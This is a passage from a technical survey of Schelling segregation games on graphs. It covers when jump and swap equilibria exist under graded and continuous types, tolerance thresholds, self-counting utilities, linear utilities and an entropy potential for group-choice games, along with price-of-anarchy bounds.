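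With three or more types the formula no longer holds, because an agent may care which other types she lives beside. Suppose that *t*₁ is 1/2 and *t*₂ is 0. An agent of type 1 has one neighbour of her own type and one of type 3, and an empty node elsewhere has neighbours of types 1 and 2. Both places are worth 1/2 in the classical game, but the empty node is worth 3/4 in the graded game, so she jumps. In other examples, an agent would jump in the classical game but gains nothing by jumping in the graded game. The two games can therefore have different equilibria, and we cannot infer from one having none that the other has none.

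Kanellopoulos and colleagues rechecked the proof for the larger trees with *k* types case by case and found that it holds for every *k* and every choice of tolerances with *t*₁ below 1. If a leaf is empty, for example, the agents who wanted to move there in the classical game still do, because any neighbor of another type keeps their utility below 1.

In the preprint *Not all Strangers are the Same*, Kanellopoulos, Kyropoulou and Voudouris (2021) proved that with three types, every tree has an equilibrium if agents completely tolerate the next type in the order and don't tolerate the type two steps away (*t*₁ = 1, *t*₂ = 0). Their construction leaves a central node empty, which splits the tree into smaller pieces, and fills the pieces so that types 1 and 3 are never neighbours. At *t*₁ = 0.99, some trees have no equilibrium. For four or more types, they proved that every tree has an equilibrium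 if agents completely tolerate every type whose distance from their own in the order is less than about half the number of types.

The preprint also fills part of a gap in the classical theory by showing that, on an ordinary grid, two types with equal numbers of agents always have a jump equilibrium, however few nodes are empty. The agents fill the grid line by line, as in the placement for grids with many empty nodes, with the empty nodes between the two colours. If there are fewer empty nodes than one line holds, each lies between a red agent and a blue one. A red agent who moved to the first empty node might have red agents as 2/3 of her neighbours, but whenever this is possible, the red agents who live next to blue ones already have at least that share. The one possible exception is the red agent right beside that node, who would have one fewer red neighbour there because she cannot be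 her own neighbour. Nobody in this placement is isolated, so it is stable at every level of tolerance.

Kanellopoulos and colleagues believe that grids and regular graphs have equilibria for every choice of tolerances, but they have not proved it.

### Types on a scale from 0 to 1

Income, age and political position do not divide people into a few groups. Bilò, Bilò and colleagues (2023), in *Schelling Games with Continuous Types*, give each agent a number between 0 and 1 as her type and study three costs that she might try to reduce:

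- **Average distance:** the average difference between her type and those of her neighbours.
- **Cutoff:** the share of her neighbours whose types differ from hers by more than a fixed amount λ.
- **Maximum distance:** the difference between her type and that of her most dissimilar neighbour.

If all types are 0 or 1 and λ is below 1, the average-distance and cutoff costs both equal the share of neighbours of the other type, which is one minus the classical utility. The rule therefore applies to both costs in the swap game. In the jump game, it also depends on the cost of being isolated, which Bilò and colleagues set to either 1 or 0. Only a cost of 1 matches the classical game, where being isolated is as bad as having only neighbours of the other type, so only that version inherits the non-existence.

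The eleven-node tree, the best-known counterexample, has an equilibrium if isolated agents have zero cost. Suppose that red agents occupy the branch of *c1* and both leaves of *c2*, blue agents occupy *a*, *b* and the branch of *c3*, and *c2* is empty. In the classical game, the two red agents below *c2* have a utility of 0, and either can raise it to 1/2 by moving to *c2*. If isolation has zero cost, they have no reason to move. Only the agents on *b* and *c1* have a positive cost, 1/3 each. Neither gains by moving to *c2*, where the red agent from *c1* would still have a cost of 1/3 and the blue agent from *b* would have only red neighbours. This does not guarantee an equilibrium on other graphs, but Bilò and colleagues prove that one exists on paths for average-distance and cutoff costs when isolation has zero cost.

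The three models in this section overlap. In a cutoff game, agents whose types differ by at most λ are friends, so it is a social-network game as long as an isolated agent's cost is 1, and equilibria exist on stars, paths and rings. An average-distance game with equally spaced types is a game with graded tolerance. With eleven types at 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, an agent's tolerance of the next type, *t*₁, is 0.9. The result for *t*₁ below 1 then gives a tree of 254 nodes on which 253 agents have no equilibrium, even though consecutive types differ by only 0.1.

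#### Why the maximum-distance game is different

With types 0 and 1, the maximum-distance cost is 1 if an agent has any neighbour of the other type and 0 otherwise. This differs from the classical game because an agent with one neighbour of the other type is as badly off as an agent with only such neighbours. On the ten-node tree, the swap between the red agent at the root and a blue agent below *h2* depended on the blue agent's utility rising from 0 to 1/3. Under the new cost, she would refuse the swap because she would still have red neighbours at the root and her cost would stay at 1.

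Bilò and colleagues proved that every sequence of swaps in the maximum-distance game ends, whatever the graph. Suppose a swap brings an agent next to a bystander and raises the bystander's cost. The bystander's new cost is the difference between their two types, so the agent who moved now has at least that cost too. Her cost was even higher before the swap, because she gained by moving. A swap can therefore raise a bystander's cost only to a level below the previous cost of one of the two movers. If we list all agents' costs from highest to lowest after each swap, the first number that changes always decreases, so the list can never return to an earlier state.

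The same argument works for jumps if an isolated agent has cost 0. It fails if that cost is 1, because an agent who leaves a friend alone can raise that friend's cost to the maximum. Bilò and colleagues give a counterexample with three agents, of types 0, 1/3 and 1, on a ring of five nodes. If the agent of type 1 is isolated, she can jump to a node beside the agent of type 1/3 and lower her cost from 1 to 2/3. If she has a neighbour, that neighbour can jump to a node beside only the remaining agent and lower its cost to 1/3. Some agent can therefore always improve, so no equilibrium exists, and the same holds for the average-distance cost. Classical jump games on rings always have an equilibrium, so continuous types create failures that the rule could not have predicted.

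| Cost | Swaps | Jumps, isolation costs 1 | Jumps, isolation costs 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance | Can fail (inherited) | Can fail (inherited), even on a ring | Guaranteed on paths |
| Cutoff | Can fail (inherited) | Can fail (inherited) | Guaranteed on paths |
| Maximum distance | Guaranteed | Can fail, even on a ring | Guaranteed |

Bilò and colleagues also simulated jumps with costly isolation on a 50 by 50 board with opposite edges joined and 2% of the squares empty. All runs ended in an equilibrium, although no theorem guaranteed it. Average-distance games took about 5,500 jumps to reach one. All squares on this board have the same degree and 50 are empty, whereas the counterexample trees have very unequal degrees and at most one empty node.

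Whether an equilibrium exists also depends on the overlap between neighbourhoods. *Metric Hedonic Games on the Line* uses the same three cost functions for agents who form disjoint groups, and a jump equilibrium always exists in that model.

### The price of anarchy covers only games with an equilibrium

Much of the work on these models concerns the quality of their equilibria, usually measured by the price of anarchy, the ratio between the best placement and the worst equilibrium. For a class of games, the price of anarchy is the largest such ratio, or the limit the ratios approach if there is no largest. The definition leaves out games without an equilibrium, since they have no worst one. Agarwal and colleagues state this exclusion explicitly, and Kanellopoulos and colleagues use the same definition.

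Agarwal and colleagues proved the following bounds for two-type games on connected graphs with *n* agents in total, including at least two strategic agents of each colour.

| Agents | Jump games | Swap games |
|---|---|---|
| All strategic, any numbers | Grows in proportion to *n* | Grows in proportion to *n* |
| All strategic, equal numbers | Between 3 and 4 | Between about 2.06 and 4 |
| Some stubborn, equal numbers of each kind | Between about 2.86 and 4 | Between about 2.67 and 4 |

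A star shows why an equilibrium can have much lower total utility than another placement when the two types are unequal in number. With two red and eight blue agents on an eleven-node star, a placement with a red agent at the centre is an equilibrium with a total utility of 10/9. With a blue agent at the centre, the total is 70/9, seven times as much.

The upper bound for jumps with equal numbers has a short proof, and it uses the existence of an equilibrium from the start. Take an equilibrium and an empty node with at least one agent next to it. If *x* of the *s* agents around that node are red, a red agent from elsewhere could get *x*/*s* there. She does not want to jump, so she must already have at least that much. Likewise, a blue agent from elsewhere must have at least (*s* − *x*)/*s*. These two numbers add up to 1, and there are *n*/2 agents of each colour, so the total would be at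 least *n*/2 if none of them lived next to the empty node. Allowing for those who do lowers the bound by at most 1. The best possible total is *n*, so the price of anarchy is at most

*n* / (*n*/2 − 1) = 2*n* / (*n* − 2).

The bound is 4 for four agents, 2.5 for ten, and close to 2 for large *n*. Kanellopoulos and colleagues showed that it cannot be improved in general. They built a 21-node graph on which five red and five blue agents have an equilibrium with a total of 4, although a total of 10 is possible.

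The bound does not apply to the same ten agents on the eleven-node tree. Its proof assumes that no agent wants to jump, and concludes that each must already have at least as much utility as jumping would give her. In every placement on this tree, some agent does want to jump. The agents are not necessarily badly off while they keep moving, though. In the four-jump loop, their total utility never falls below 7 1/3, far above the 4 that the bound guarantees in an equilibrium.

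The price of stability compares the best placement with the best equilibrium instead of the worst, and the same condition applies. Agarwal and colleagues used the tree with the side node *w* to show that even the best equilibrium can be worse than the best placement. The tree's only equilibrium has a total of 33/4, but another placement reaches 34/4, a ratio of 34/33. With a little tolerance between the colours, the tree has no equilibrium and is no longer counted. A lower price of stability in a new model could therefore mean that its equilibria are better, or that games with poor equilibria no longer have an equilibrium at all. Kanellopoulos and colleagues later found classical games in which the ratio for the best equilibrium is close to 2, which is about the most that the bound on the worst equilibrium allows in large games.

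Lower bounds on the price of anarchy carry over to more general models, as the counterexamples do, because the bad equilibria still exist in those models. Upper bounds do not carry over, and Agarwal and colleagues point out that theirs depend on the number of agents of each type, so they do not extend directly to social networks.

A bound on the price of anarchy applies to a particular game only if that game has an equilibrium, which is NP-complete to decide in general. For swaps in the maximum-distance game, an equilibrium always exists, so a bound covers every game in the class. Bilò and colleagues proved that the price of anarchy for these games, measured by total cost, grows in proportion to *n*. On a path of eight nodes, for example, agents of types 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 in that order are in equilibrium with a total cost of 6, whereas sorting them by type would cost 2.

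## Does a tolerance threshold, or counting oneself, restore equilibria?

The four-jump loop on the eleven-node tree would not start if agents were content when two-thirds of their neighbours were of their own type, as they might be in Schelling's own model. Either this change or counting each agent as part of her own neighbourhood gives both trees an equilibrium. In swap games with two types, a threshold of at most one-half guarantees an equilibrium on every graph. In jump games, neither change guarantees one if some agents are stubborn, and the question is largely open if none are.

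### Swaps between tolerant agents

An agent whose share of friends is at least the threshold τ is content and does not move, so every profitable swap involves two discontent agents of different colours.

If τ is at most 1/2, a discontent agent has more strangers than friends around her. Chauhan and colleagues used this to prove that the number of mixed edges, which join agents of different colours, is a potential function on every graph. Suppose that the red agent in a swap has *f*₁ friends and *e*₁ strangers as neighbours, the blue agent has *f*₂ and *e*₂, and they are not neighbours themselves. As on regular graphs, the swap exchanges mixed and matching edges at their two nodes, so the number of mixed edges falls by

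(*e*₁ − *f*₁) + (*e*₂ − *f*₂),

which is at least 2.

The published proof does not treat neighbours separately, but swaps between neighbours need a further step. The edge between two neighbours is mixed both before and after they swap, so the number of mixed edges falls by 2 less than it would if they were not adjacent. The fall could be zero if each agent had exactly one more stranger than friends. Their shares would then be *f*₁/(2*f*₁ + 1) and *f*₂/(2*f*₂ + 1), and the swap would exchange them, so the agents could not both gain. Every profitable swap therefore removes at least one mixed edge, and play ends after at most *m* swaps on a graph with *m* edges.

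The argument involves only the two agents who move, so it also holds if other agents are stubborn. It makes deciding whether an equilibrium exists trivial at these thresholds, whereas the hardness proof by Kreisel and colleagues assumes a threshold of 1.

Chauhan and colleagues give an example of an equilibrium between tolerant agents in which every blue agent is discontent, although another placement would make everybody content. Discontent agents in an equilibrium must have the same colour if they are not neighbours. Chauhan and colleagues state this for all discontent agents, but a star with a red agent at the centre, one red leaf and three blue leaves is a counterexample. Every placement of these agents is an equilibrium, and at τ = 1/2 everyone except the red leaf is discontent. Echzell and colleagues proved that finding the placement with the most content agents is NP-hard at τ = 1/2,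 even though swapping leads quickly to an equilibrium.

### Why one-half is the limit for swaps

When the threshold is above 1/2, an agent can have more friends than strangers and still be discontent. Her swap may then break up more matching pairs than it creates, and convergence is no longer guaranteed. For every threshold strictly between 1/2 and 1, Echzell and colleagues built a graph with a loop of four swaps in which exactly one swap is profitable at each step, so the agents repeat the loop forever.

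Only four agents move, and the others are content in large cliques of their own colour. Cliques of moderate size are enough at a threshold of 0.6, but thresholds closer to 1/2 require larger ones. The first swap raises one agent's share from 1/3 to 9/20 and her partner's from 11/20 to 2/3. The first agent then swaps with a different agent, and their shares rise from 9/20 to 19/40 and from 21/40 to 11/20. Two more swaps of the same kind, with the colours exchanged, restore the original pattern. The agents who leave positions where most of their neighbours are friends are still below the threshold, because those friends make up only slightly more than half of their neighbours.

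No other swap is ever available, so play from this start cannot reach an equilibrium, and the game is therefore not weakly acyclic. These graphs cannot be regular, because on regular graphs every sequence of swaps ends, whatever the threshold.

The guarantee below one-half depends on having only two types. Any stranger to the red agent is then a friend of the blue agent who replaces her, whereas with three types a stranger to one may also be a stranger to the other. For three or more types, Echzell and colleagues found loops with a single profitable swap at each step, at every threshold between 0 and 1.

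### Jumps between tolerant agents

Tolerance helps less with jumps, because an agent who jumps can leave a friend with no neighbours. On regular graphs of degree *d*, Echzell and colleagues proved that agents always stop jumping eventually if τ is at most 2/*d*. An agent with two friends is then content whoever her other neighbours are, so anyone who jumps has at most one friend, and she never has fewer after the jump than before.

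Their potential function gives each mixed edge the value 1, each edge with exactly one empty end the value *c*, and all other edges 0, where *c* is slightly below 1/2. Suppose that an agent jumps from a node with *f* friends and *g* empty nodes next to it to one with *f*′ friends and *g*′ empty nodes. Since both nodes have degree *d*, the sum over all edges falls by

(*f*′ − *f*) + (1 − 2*c*)(*g*′ − *g*).

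If she gains a friend, the first term is at least 1. The second may be negative, but *g* and *g*′ differ by at most *d*, so it cannot cancel the first if 1 − 2*c* is below 1/*d*. If she has as many friends as before, she can gain only by having fewer strangers. She then has more empty nodes around her, and the second term is positive. If 1 − 2*c* is 1/(*d* + 1), every jump lowers the sum by at least 1/(*d* + 1), so there are at most (*d* + 1)*m* jumps.

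The bound of 2/*d* is sharp, because for any higher threshold some *d*-regular graph has the cycle described earlier, in which the first agent leaves a node where her share is exactly 2/*d*. On a ring, 2/*d* is 1, so the guarantee covers every threshold. On a board with joined edges where each square has eight neighbours, the guarantee stops at 1/4, below the thresholds of 1/3 and 1/2 that Schelling tried. Jumps on such a board may still always end at higher thresholds, since the cycle needs a specially built graph.

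If degrees may differ, no positive threshold is low enough to guarantee convergence on all graphs. Echzell and colleagues ruled out a potential function for every τ between 0 and 1 using a loop of jumps with four red agents, a clique of blue agents and one empty node. Only one jump is profitable at each step, so weak acyclicity fails at all these thresholds too. The clique has more than 4/τ agents, so the degrees grow as the threshold falls.

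On any one graph, a low enough threshold guarantees an equilibrium. If no node has more than Δ neighbours and τ is at most 1/Δ, a single neighbouring friend makes an agent content. An agent jumps only if she has no neighbouring friends, and she moves next to at least one. Both then stay content and never move again, so each agent jumps at most once and the jumps must end. Echzell and colleagues use this argument for regular graphs in a related game, but it requires only the bound on the degree.

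### How tolerant the agents on the two trees must be

None of these cycles proves that a game has no equilibrium, so we have to return to the two trees to find thresholds at which there is certainly none.

On the ten-node tree, an agent's share can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Any threshold above 2/3 keeps these values in the same order, so the same swaps are profitable as in the classical game and there is still no equilibrium. On the eleven-node tree, the highest share below 1 is 3/4, which the agent on *b* has when three of her four neighbours are friends, so any threshold above 3/4 leaves the classical jump game unchanged. Agarwal and colleagues give both ranges.

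The range for jumps also begins at 2/3. At thresholds above 2/3 and up to 3/4, the only change is that an agent on *b* with exactly three friends is now content. The proof for the eleven-node tree uses her wish to move only when a leaf is empty and the agent on the hub above it has her colour, say red. In that case, *b* and three of its four neighbours are red and the fourth is blue, so there is only one other red agent. That agent cannot fill all the leaves below the other two red hubs, so a red agent on one of those hubs has a blue agent below her. This red agent's share of friends is at most 2/3, so she jumps to the empty leaf.

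At a threshold of 2/3 or less, both trees have an equilibrium. In the reference placement on the eleven-node tree, the blue agent on *c3* has 2/3 and is now content. The agents on *b* and *c2* have 1/2, but either would get 0 on the empty leaf. On the ten-node tree, we can use the placement in which the red agent at the root previously wanted to swap with a blue agent below *h2*. The agent at the root has 2/3 and no longer wants to move. Only the red agent on *h2* and the two blue agents below her can be discontent, and she would get 0 on either leaf, so she would refuse to swap. With five agents of each colour, 2/3 is therefore the highest threshold at which either tree has an equilibrium.

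Stubborn agents lower these limits considerably. In their hardness proof, Agarwal and colleagues added stubborn neighbours to the ten-node tree. With enough of these neighbours, every utility on the tree is arbitrarily close to 1/2, and there is still no equilibrium. Swap games with stubborn agents can therefore lack an equilibrium at any threshold above 1/2, where the guarantee ends.

For jumps, the gadget can be adapted to have three free nodes, *x*, *y* and *z*, and two red strategic agents. Nodes *x* and *y* are adjacent. Node *x* also has one stubborn blue neighbour, *y* has one red and six blue, and *z* has two red and five blue. An agent on *x* has a share of 1/2 if the other agent is on *y*, and 0 otherwise. An agent on *y* has a share of 1/4 if the other agent is on *x*, and 1/7 otherwise. An agent on *z* always has a share of 2/7. When the agents are on *x* and *y*, the one on *y*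 gains by moving to *z*. The one on *x* then gains by moving to *y*, and the one on *z* by moving to *x*, which restores the first placement. These are the only three placements, so no equilibrium exists at any threshold above 2/7, including Schelling's one-third. Adding more blue neighbours to *y* and *z* brings this bound as close to 0 as we like.

The table covers two types and all graphs. "Unknown" means that the results above include neither a proof nor a counterexample.

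| Game | Threshold | Moves always end, without stubborn agents | Equilibrium always exists, without stubborn agents | Equilibrium always exists, with stubborn agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | Up to 1/2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Swap | Above 1/2, up to 2/3 | No | Unknown | No |
| Swap | Above 2/3 | No | No | No |
| Jump | Above 0, up to 2/3 | No | Unknown | No |
| Jump | Above 2/3 | No | No | No |

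### Two ways to count oneself

Agarwal and colleagues also considered agents who would rather be alone than surrounded by strangers, a preference they call enemy aversion. They include the agent among her own friends, so that with *f* friends and *e* strangers as neighbours her utility is

(*f* + 1) / (*f* + *e* + 1).

An isolated agent now has a utility of 1 and is content. Among agents whose neighbors are all strangers, those with fewer neighbors are better off.

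*Modified Schelling Games* (Kanellopoulos, Kyropoulou and Voudouris, 2020) counts the agent in the size of her neighbourhood but not among her friends, which gives a utility of *f* / (*f* + *e* + 1). She then prefers two friends to one when she has no other neighbours, as most people presumably would, whereas a classical agent is indifferent. Agarwal and colleagues describe this utility as a variant of enemy aversion, but the two utilities treat isolation in opposite ways.

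| Neighbours | Classical | Agent counts as her own friend | Agent counts only towards the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One friend | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Two friends | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| One stranger | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Three strangers | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Two friends, one stranger | 2/3 | 3/4 | 1/2 |

With enemy aversion, the eleven-node tree has an equilibrium. It is the reference placement with the blue agent on *c2* moved to the empty leaf below her, which leaves *c2* empty. The two blue agents below *c2* are then isolated. In the classical game one of them would move up to *c2*, but here both have a utility of 1. Only the agents on *b* and *c3* have less, 3/4 each. Neither moves to *c2*, because the agent from *c3* would again have two friends and one stranger there, and the agent from *b* would have two strangers and a utility of 1/3.

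Agents can also reach such a placement by jumping. In the reference placement, the agent on *c3* still raises her utility from 3/4 to 1 by jumping to the empty leaf. The two friends she leaves behind are now happy to be alone, so the loop stops after one jump, at the same equilibrium with *c2* and *c3* exchanged.

The last placement in the proof is a swap equilibrium for the ten-node tree too. The blue agent below *h2* has one stranger as a neighbour and a utility of 1/2. At the root she would have one friend and two strangers as neighbours, and her utility would still be 1/2, so she would not swap. No other pair gains by swapping either.

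In the version by Kanellopoulos and colleagues, the reference placement on the eleven-node tree is stable. The agent on *c3* has utility 1/2 and would also get 1/2 on the leaf, where having one friend is worth less than before, so she gains nothing by moving.

### Enemy aversion and stubborn agents

Agarwal and colleagues report that with stubborn agents, jump games with enemy aversion can still lack an equilibrium, and that the ideas behind their gadget produce examples. The numbers have to be different, since the new utility changes the order of the nodes. The following choice works for two red strategic agents:

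| Node | Stubborn neighbours | Utility if the other agent is not next door | Utility if she is |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 1 red, 2 blue | 1/2 | 3/5 |
| *y* | 7 red, 7 blue | 8/15 | 9/16 |
| *z* | 3 red, 3 blue | 4/7 | – |

If *z* is empty, the agent on *y* moves there and gains 4/7 − 9/16 = 1/112. If *y* is empty, the agent on *x* moves to *y*, and if *x* is empty, the agent on *z* moves to *x*. Either agent would be satisfied alone, but every free node is adjacent to a stubborn agent.

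In 2021 Agarwal and colleagues wrote that it was still open whether every game with enemy aversion has an equilibrium when all agents are strategic. They also noted that their algorithm for trees can be adapted to the new utility.

We can at least rule out a potential function by turning the gadget into a game without stubborn agents. We replace each of the 23 stubborn agents with an ordinary agent of the same colour, and attach to her node a leaf occupied by a friend. We then join one of the blue neighbours of *y* to one of the blue neighbours of *z* to connect the graph. The result is a tree with 49 nodes, 24 red agents and 24 blue agents.

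The agents who replaced the stubborn ones cannot gain by moving. The red ones have no blue neighbours, so their utility is 1, as it is for everyone on the new leaves. A blue one has utility at least 2/3 even with a red agent on the free node beside her, and a blue agent would never get more than 3/5 at the empty node. Exactly one jump is therefore profitable at each step, so the two original agents keep circling through *x*, *y* and *z*, and the game is not weakly acyclic.

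Yet the same game has an equilibrium in which everyone's utility is 1. If *y* is empty, the rest of the tree splits into a piece of 7 nodes around *x*, a piece of 15 nodes around *z*, and 13 pairs. The 24 red agents can fill the two large pieces and one pair, and the blue agents the other 12 pairs, so that nobody has a neighbour of the other colour.

### What later work has settled

Kanellopoulos and colleagues proved that in their version, jumps always end if all agents are of the same type. Each agent then wants more neighbours, so every jump raises the number of pairs of neighbouring agents. With two or more types, they report that jumps can continue forever, but this does not settle whether an equilibrium exists.

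Most of their paper concerns the quality of equilibria in games that have them. The price of anarchy is exactly 4 when the two types have the same number of agents, at least two each. If the types may differ in size, it is 2*n*(*n* − 2)/(*n* + 2) for *n* agents, or about 13 for ten agents.

*An Entropy Potential for Type-Composition Games* (Alimi, de la Haye and colleagues, 2026) gives a potential function for agents who count themselves but choose between separate groups instead of places on a graph. Each agent wants the largest possible share of her own type in her group. With two types, each group has a number of distinct sequences of types that its members could form by standing in a line, and the potential is the product of these numbers over all groups. When an agent changes groups, the product is multiplied by her old share divided by her new one, so it falls whenever her share rises.

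For example, suppose one group has two red and two blue members and another has a single red member. The first group can form six patterns and the second can form one, so the product is 6. If a red agent moves from the first group to the second, her share rises from 1/2 to 1. The first group can now form three patterns and the second can still form one, so the product falls to 3.

Alimi and colleagues use the logarithm of this product, which roughly measures how mixed the groups are. They show that with two types, play ends after at most on the order of *n*³ moves. The result holds at every tolerance threshold. Previously, equilibria for groups of this kind were known to exist only at thresholds up to one-half. The result also covers jump games with enemy aversion on graphs made of separate cliques, where all the agents in a clique share one neighbourhood.

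On other graphs, neighbourhoods overlap, and a jump changes the mix around each of the agent's old and new neighbours differently. The 49-node tree shows that no potential function works for all of these graphs. A proof that enemy aversion always allows an equilibrium would therefore have to construct the equilibrium or use some other argument.

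## Does counting friends instead of taking their share restore equilibria?

If agents care about the number of friends they have rather than the share of their neighbours who are friends, every game has an equilibrium, on every graph and for both jumps and swaps, even with stubborn agents. Caring about shares does not by itself prevent an equilibrium, since agents who choose among separate groups also reach one when they want a large share of their own type. The games without an equilibrium combine shares with overlapping neighbourhoods.

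### A potential function for every graph

Agarwal and colleagues consider agents with a linear utility. An agent with *f* friends and *e* strangers as neighbours gets

*u* = α*f* − β*e*,

where α and β are the same for everyone and neither is negative. If α is 1 and β is 0, she simply counts her friends. If both are 1, she subtracts the strangers from the friends. An isolated agent gets 0.

Let Φ be the sum of these values over all agents. It includes a value for each stubborn agent, although stubborn agents never act on it. Suppose that an agent jumps to a node where she has *f*′ friends and *e*′ strangers as neighbours. Her gain is

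*g* = α(*f*′ − *f*) − β(*e*′ − *e*).

The jump also affects the agents she leaves and the agents she joins. Each friend she leaves loses α and each friend she joins gains α, for a total of α(*f*′ − *f*). Each stranger she leaves gains β and each stranger she joins loses β, for a total of −β(*e*′ − *e*). For an agent next to both nodes, the two changes cancel. The other agents together therefore gain *g*, and Φ rises by 2*g*.

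Every profitable jump thus raises Φ, so play must end in an equilibrium. By the same calculation, a profitable swap raises Φ by twice the sum of the two agents' gains. Agarwal and colleagues adapted this argument from Bogomolnaia and Jackson's 2002 argument for agents who form coalitions. The argument requires only that any two neighbours value each other equally, so it also applies when an arbitrary social network determines who is friends with whom.

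Agents reach an equilibrium in a polynomial number of moves. If *M* pairs of neighbours are friends and *X* pairs are strangers, then Φ = 2(α*M* − β*X*). In a swap game, *M* + *X* always equals the number of edges, *m*, so every profitable swap raises *M* and there are at most *m* swaps. In a jump game, *M* and *X* can take at most (*m* + 1)(*m* + 2)/2 combinations of values, and no combination can recur. Agarwal and colleagues' bound, on the order of *n*² moves for *n* agents, assumes that neither *M* nor *X* exceeds *n*, which is false on dense graphs.

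If nobody is stubborn, Φ is the total utility. No profitable move then exists from a placement with the highest total utility, so that placement is an equilibrium and the price of stability is 1. In the classical game, the best placement can have nearly twice the total utility of the best equilibrium.

Agents who follow profitable moves may still stop at an equilibrium much worse than the best placement. Suppose two red and eight blue agents on the star each count their friends. With a red agent at the centre, nobody can gain by jumping, yet the counts sum to only 2, compared with 14 when a blue agent is at the centre. Finding the best placement is also hard in general. In a swap game with equal numbers of red and blue agents, it means splitting the graph into two equal halves with as few edges between them as possible, which is NP-hard.

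### The two trees under the new rule

On the eleven-node tree, the four-jump loop starts when the blue agent on *c3*, which has two friends and one stranger as neighbors, jumps to the empty leaf. The table gives the utility of each of the first two agents to jump, before and after its own jump, under different rules.

| Rule | Agent on *c3* jumps to the leaf | Agent below *c3* then jumps to *c3* |
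|---|---|---|
| Share of friends | 2/3 → 1 | 0 → 1/2 |
| Number of friends (α = 1, β = 0) | 2 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| Friends minus strangers (α = β = 1) | 1 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
| Strangers count double (α = 1, β = 2) | 0 → 1 | 0 → −1 |

With linear utility, the jump from *c3* changes the agent's utility by β − α, and the jump to *c3* changes the other agent's by α − β. These changes cannot both be positive, so the four-jump loop cannot occur.

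If α is at least β, the reference placement is stable. The agent on *c3* does not gain by leaving. The agent on *c2* has utility α − β and would be alone on the leaf, with utility 0. The red agent on *b* has 2α − 2β and would get −β on the leaf. Every other agent has at least α, which is the most any agent can get on the leaf.

If α is smaller than β, the placement after the first jump is stable instead. The two agents below *c3* would rather stay alone than move to *c3*, where they would be next to the red agent on *b*, and no other agent gains by moving there.

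On the ten-node tree, the red agent at the root and a blue agent below *h2* no longer agree to swap, because the red agent would gain β − α and the blue agent α − β, which can't both be positive. The placement has six matching pairs, and no arrangement of five red and five blue agents on this tree has more. Since every profitable swap raises the number of matching pairs, the placement is stable for all values of α and β.

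### Why the argument fails for shares

The first jump in the loop shows the problem with taking shares. If agents count friends instead, the agent who leaves *c3* loses 1. The two agents below *c3* also lose 1 each and the agent on *c2* gains 1, so the other agents lose 1 in total, as she does.

If agents instead care about the share of their neighbours who are friends, she gains 1/3 but the others together lose 5/3. The others' total change does not equal hers because each agent divides by her own number of neighbours, so the same friendship can be worth more to one friend than to the other.

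The argument works again when every agent divides by the same number. In a swap game on a regular graph, every agent has *d* neighbours, so her share is a linear utility with α = 1/*d* and β = 0. In a jump game on the same graph, agents have different numbers of neighbours because some nodes are empty. Jumps would always end if agents divided by *d* instead, counting each empty neighbouring node as a stranger.

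### Shares in separate groups

Suppose agents choose among groups instead of nodes, and everyone in a group is a neighbour of everyone else in it. Gadea Harder, Krogmann and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Resource Selection with Homophilic Agents*, give the example of families choosing a school. Each family can reach only some schools and wants enough pupils of its own ethnicity at the one it picks. An agent's utility is the share of her group that is of her own type, counting herself, up to a threshold τ.

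Total utility is not a potential function here. If a red agent leaves a group of two red and three blue agents to join a lone blue agent, her share rises from 2/5 to 1/2, but total utility falls from 3.6 to 3.5. Gadea Harder and colleagues' own example of this does not work, because the moving agent's share falls from 19/100 to 2/11. They show that with τ = 1, total utility rises at every move if agents consider only a group's current mix and ignore how joining would change it. Such an agent would not join the lone blue agent, whose group has no red members.

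The entropy potential of Alimi and colleagues works for agents who do foresee their own effect, and for any number of types. For a group of *N* agents with *n*₁, *n*₂, ..., *n*ₖ members of the *k* types, the number of possible sequences of types is

*N*! / (*n*₁! · *n*₂! · ... · *n*ₖ!).

The potential is the sum of the logarithms of these numbers over all groups. For a large group, the logarithm is approximately *N* times the Shannon entropy of its mix of types, which measures how unpredictable a randomly chosen member's type is.

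To see how a move changes the potential, suppose that an agent leaves a group of *N* agents, *n* of them of her type. Removing her replaces *N*! by (*N* − 1)! and *n*! by (*n* − 1)!, which multiplies that group's number of sequences by *n*/*N*, her old share. If the group she joins had *N*′ members, *n*′ of them of her type, its number is multiplied by (*N*′ + 1)/(*n*′ + 1), which is one divided by her new share. All other factors cancel, so the potential changes by

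log(old share) − log(new share).

The number of sequences therefore falls whenever her share rises. In the example, it falls from 10 to 8, a ratio of 4/5, which equals 2/5 divided by 1/2.

The same formula limits the number of moves. A group of *N* agents can form at most *k*^*N* sequences, so with *n* agents the potential lies between 0 and *n* log *k*. Two different shares differ by a factor of at least 1 + 1/*n*², so each move lowers the potential by at least about 1/*n*². Play therefore ends after O(*n*³ log *k*) moves.

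### Open questions that the entropy potential settled

Gadea Harder and colleagues had conjectured that moves also end at thresholds above one-half, but they could prove only that there is an arrangement in which no agent can more than double her utility by moving. The entropy potential proves the conjecture, because an agent with a threshold still moves only if her share rises. Alimi and colleagues also extended the result to any number of types.

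They also settled a question about agents with the opposite taste. In the Bakers and Millers game from *Fractional Hedonic Games* (2017), millers want to be where there are many bakers and few other millers, and bakers want the reverse. If everybody can go anywhere, putting all agents in one place is an equilibrium, because nobody wants to leave.

Krogmann, Lenzner and Skopalik (2025), in *The Bakers and Millers Game with Restricted Locations*, studied the case where each baker can reach only some locations. They proved that an equilibrium exists by giving an algorithm that finds one. The algorithm gathers the bakers in as few locations as it can, adds the millers one by one where each does best, and then rearranges the bakers. The proof relies on the millers being free to go anywhere, and they left open whether the game has a potential function.

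The entropy potential also applies to this game. Each agent wants a smaller share of her own type, so every profitable move raises the potential instead of lowering it. Alimi and colleagues conclude that play always ends, even if both bakers and millers can reach only some locations.

### Agents who leave themselves out

The agents in these models count themselves, unlike classical Schelling agents. This difference could matter, because counting oneself changes what happens on the two trees. However, a small change to the entropy formula makes it cover the classical utility in separate groups.

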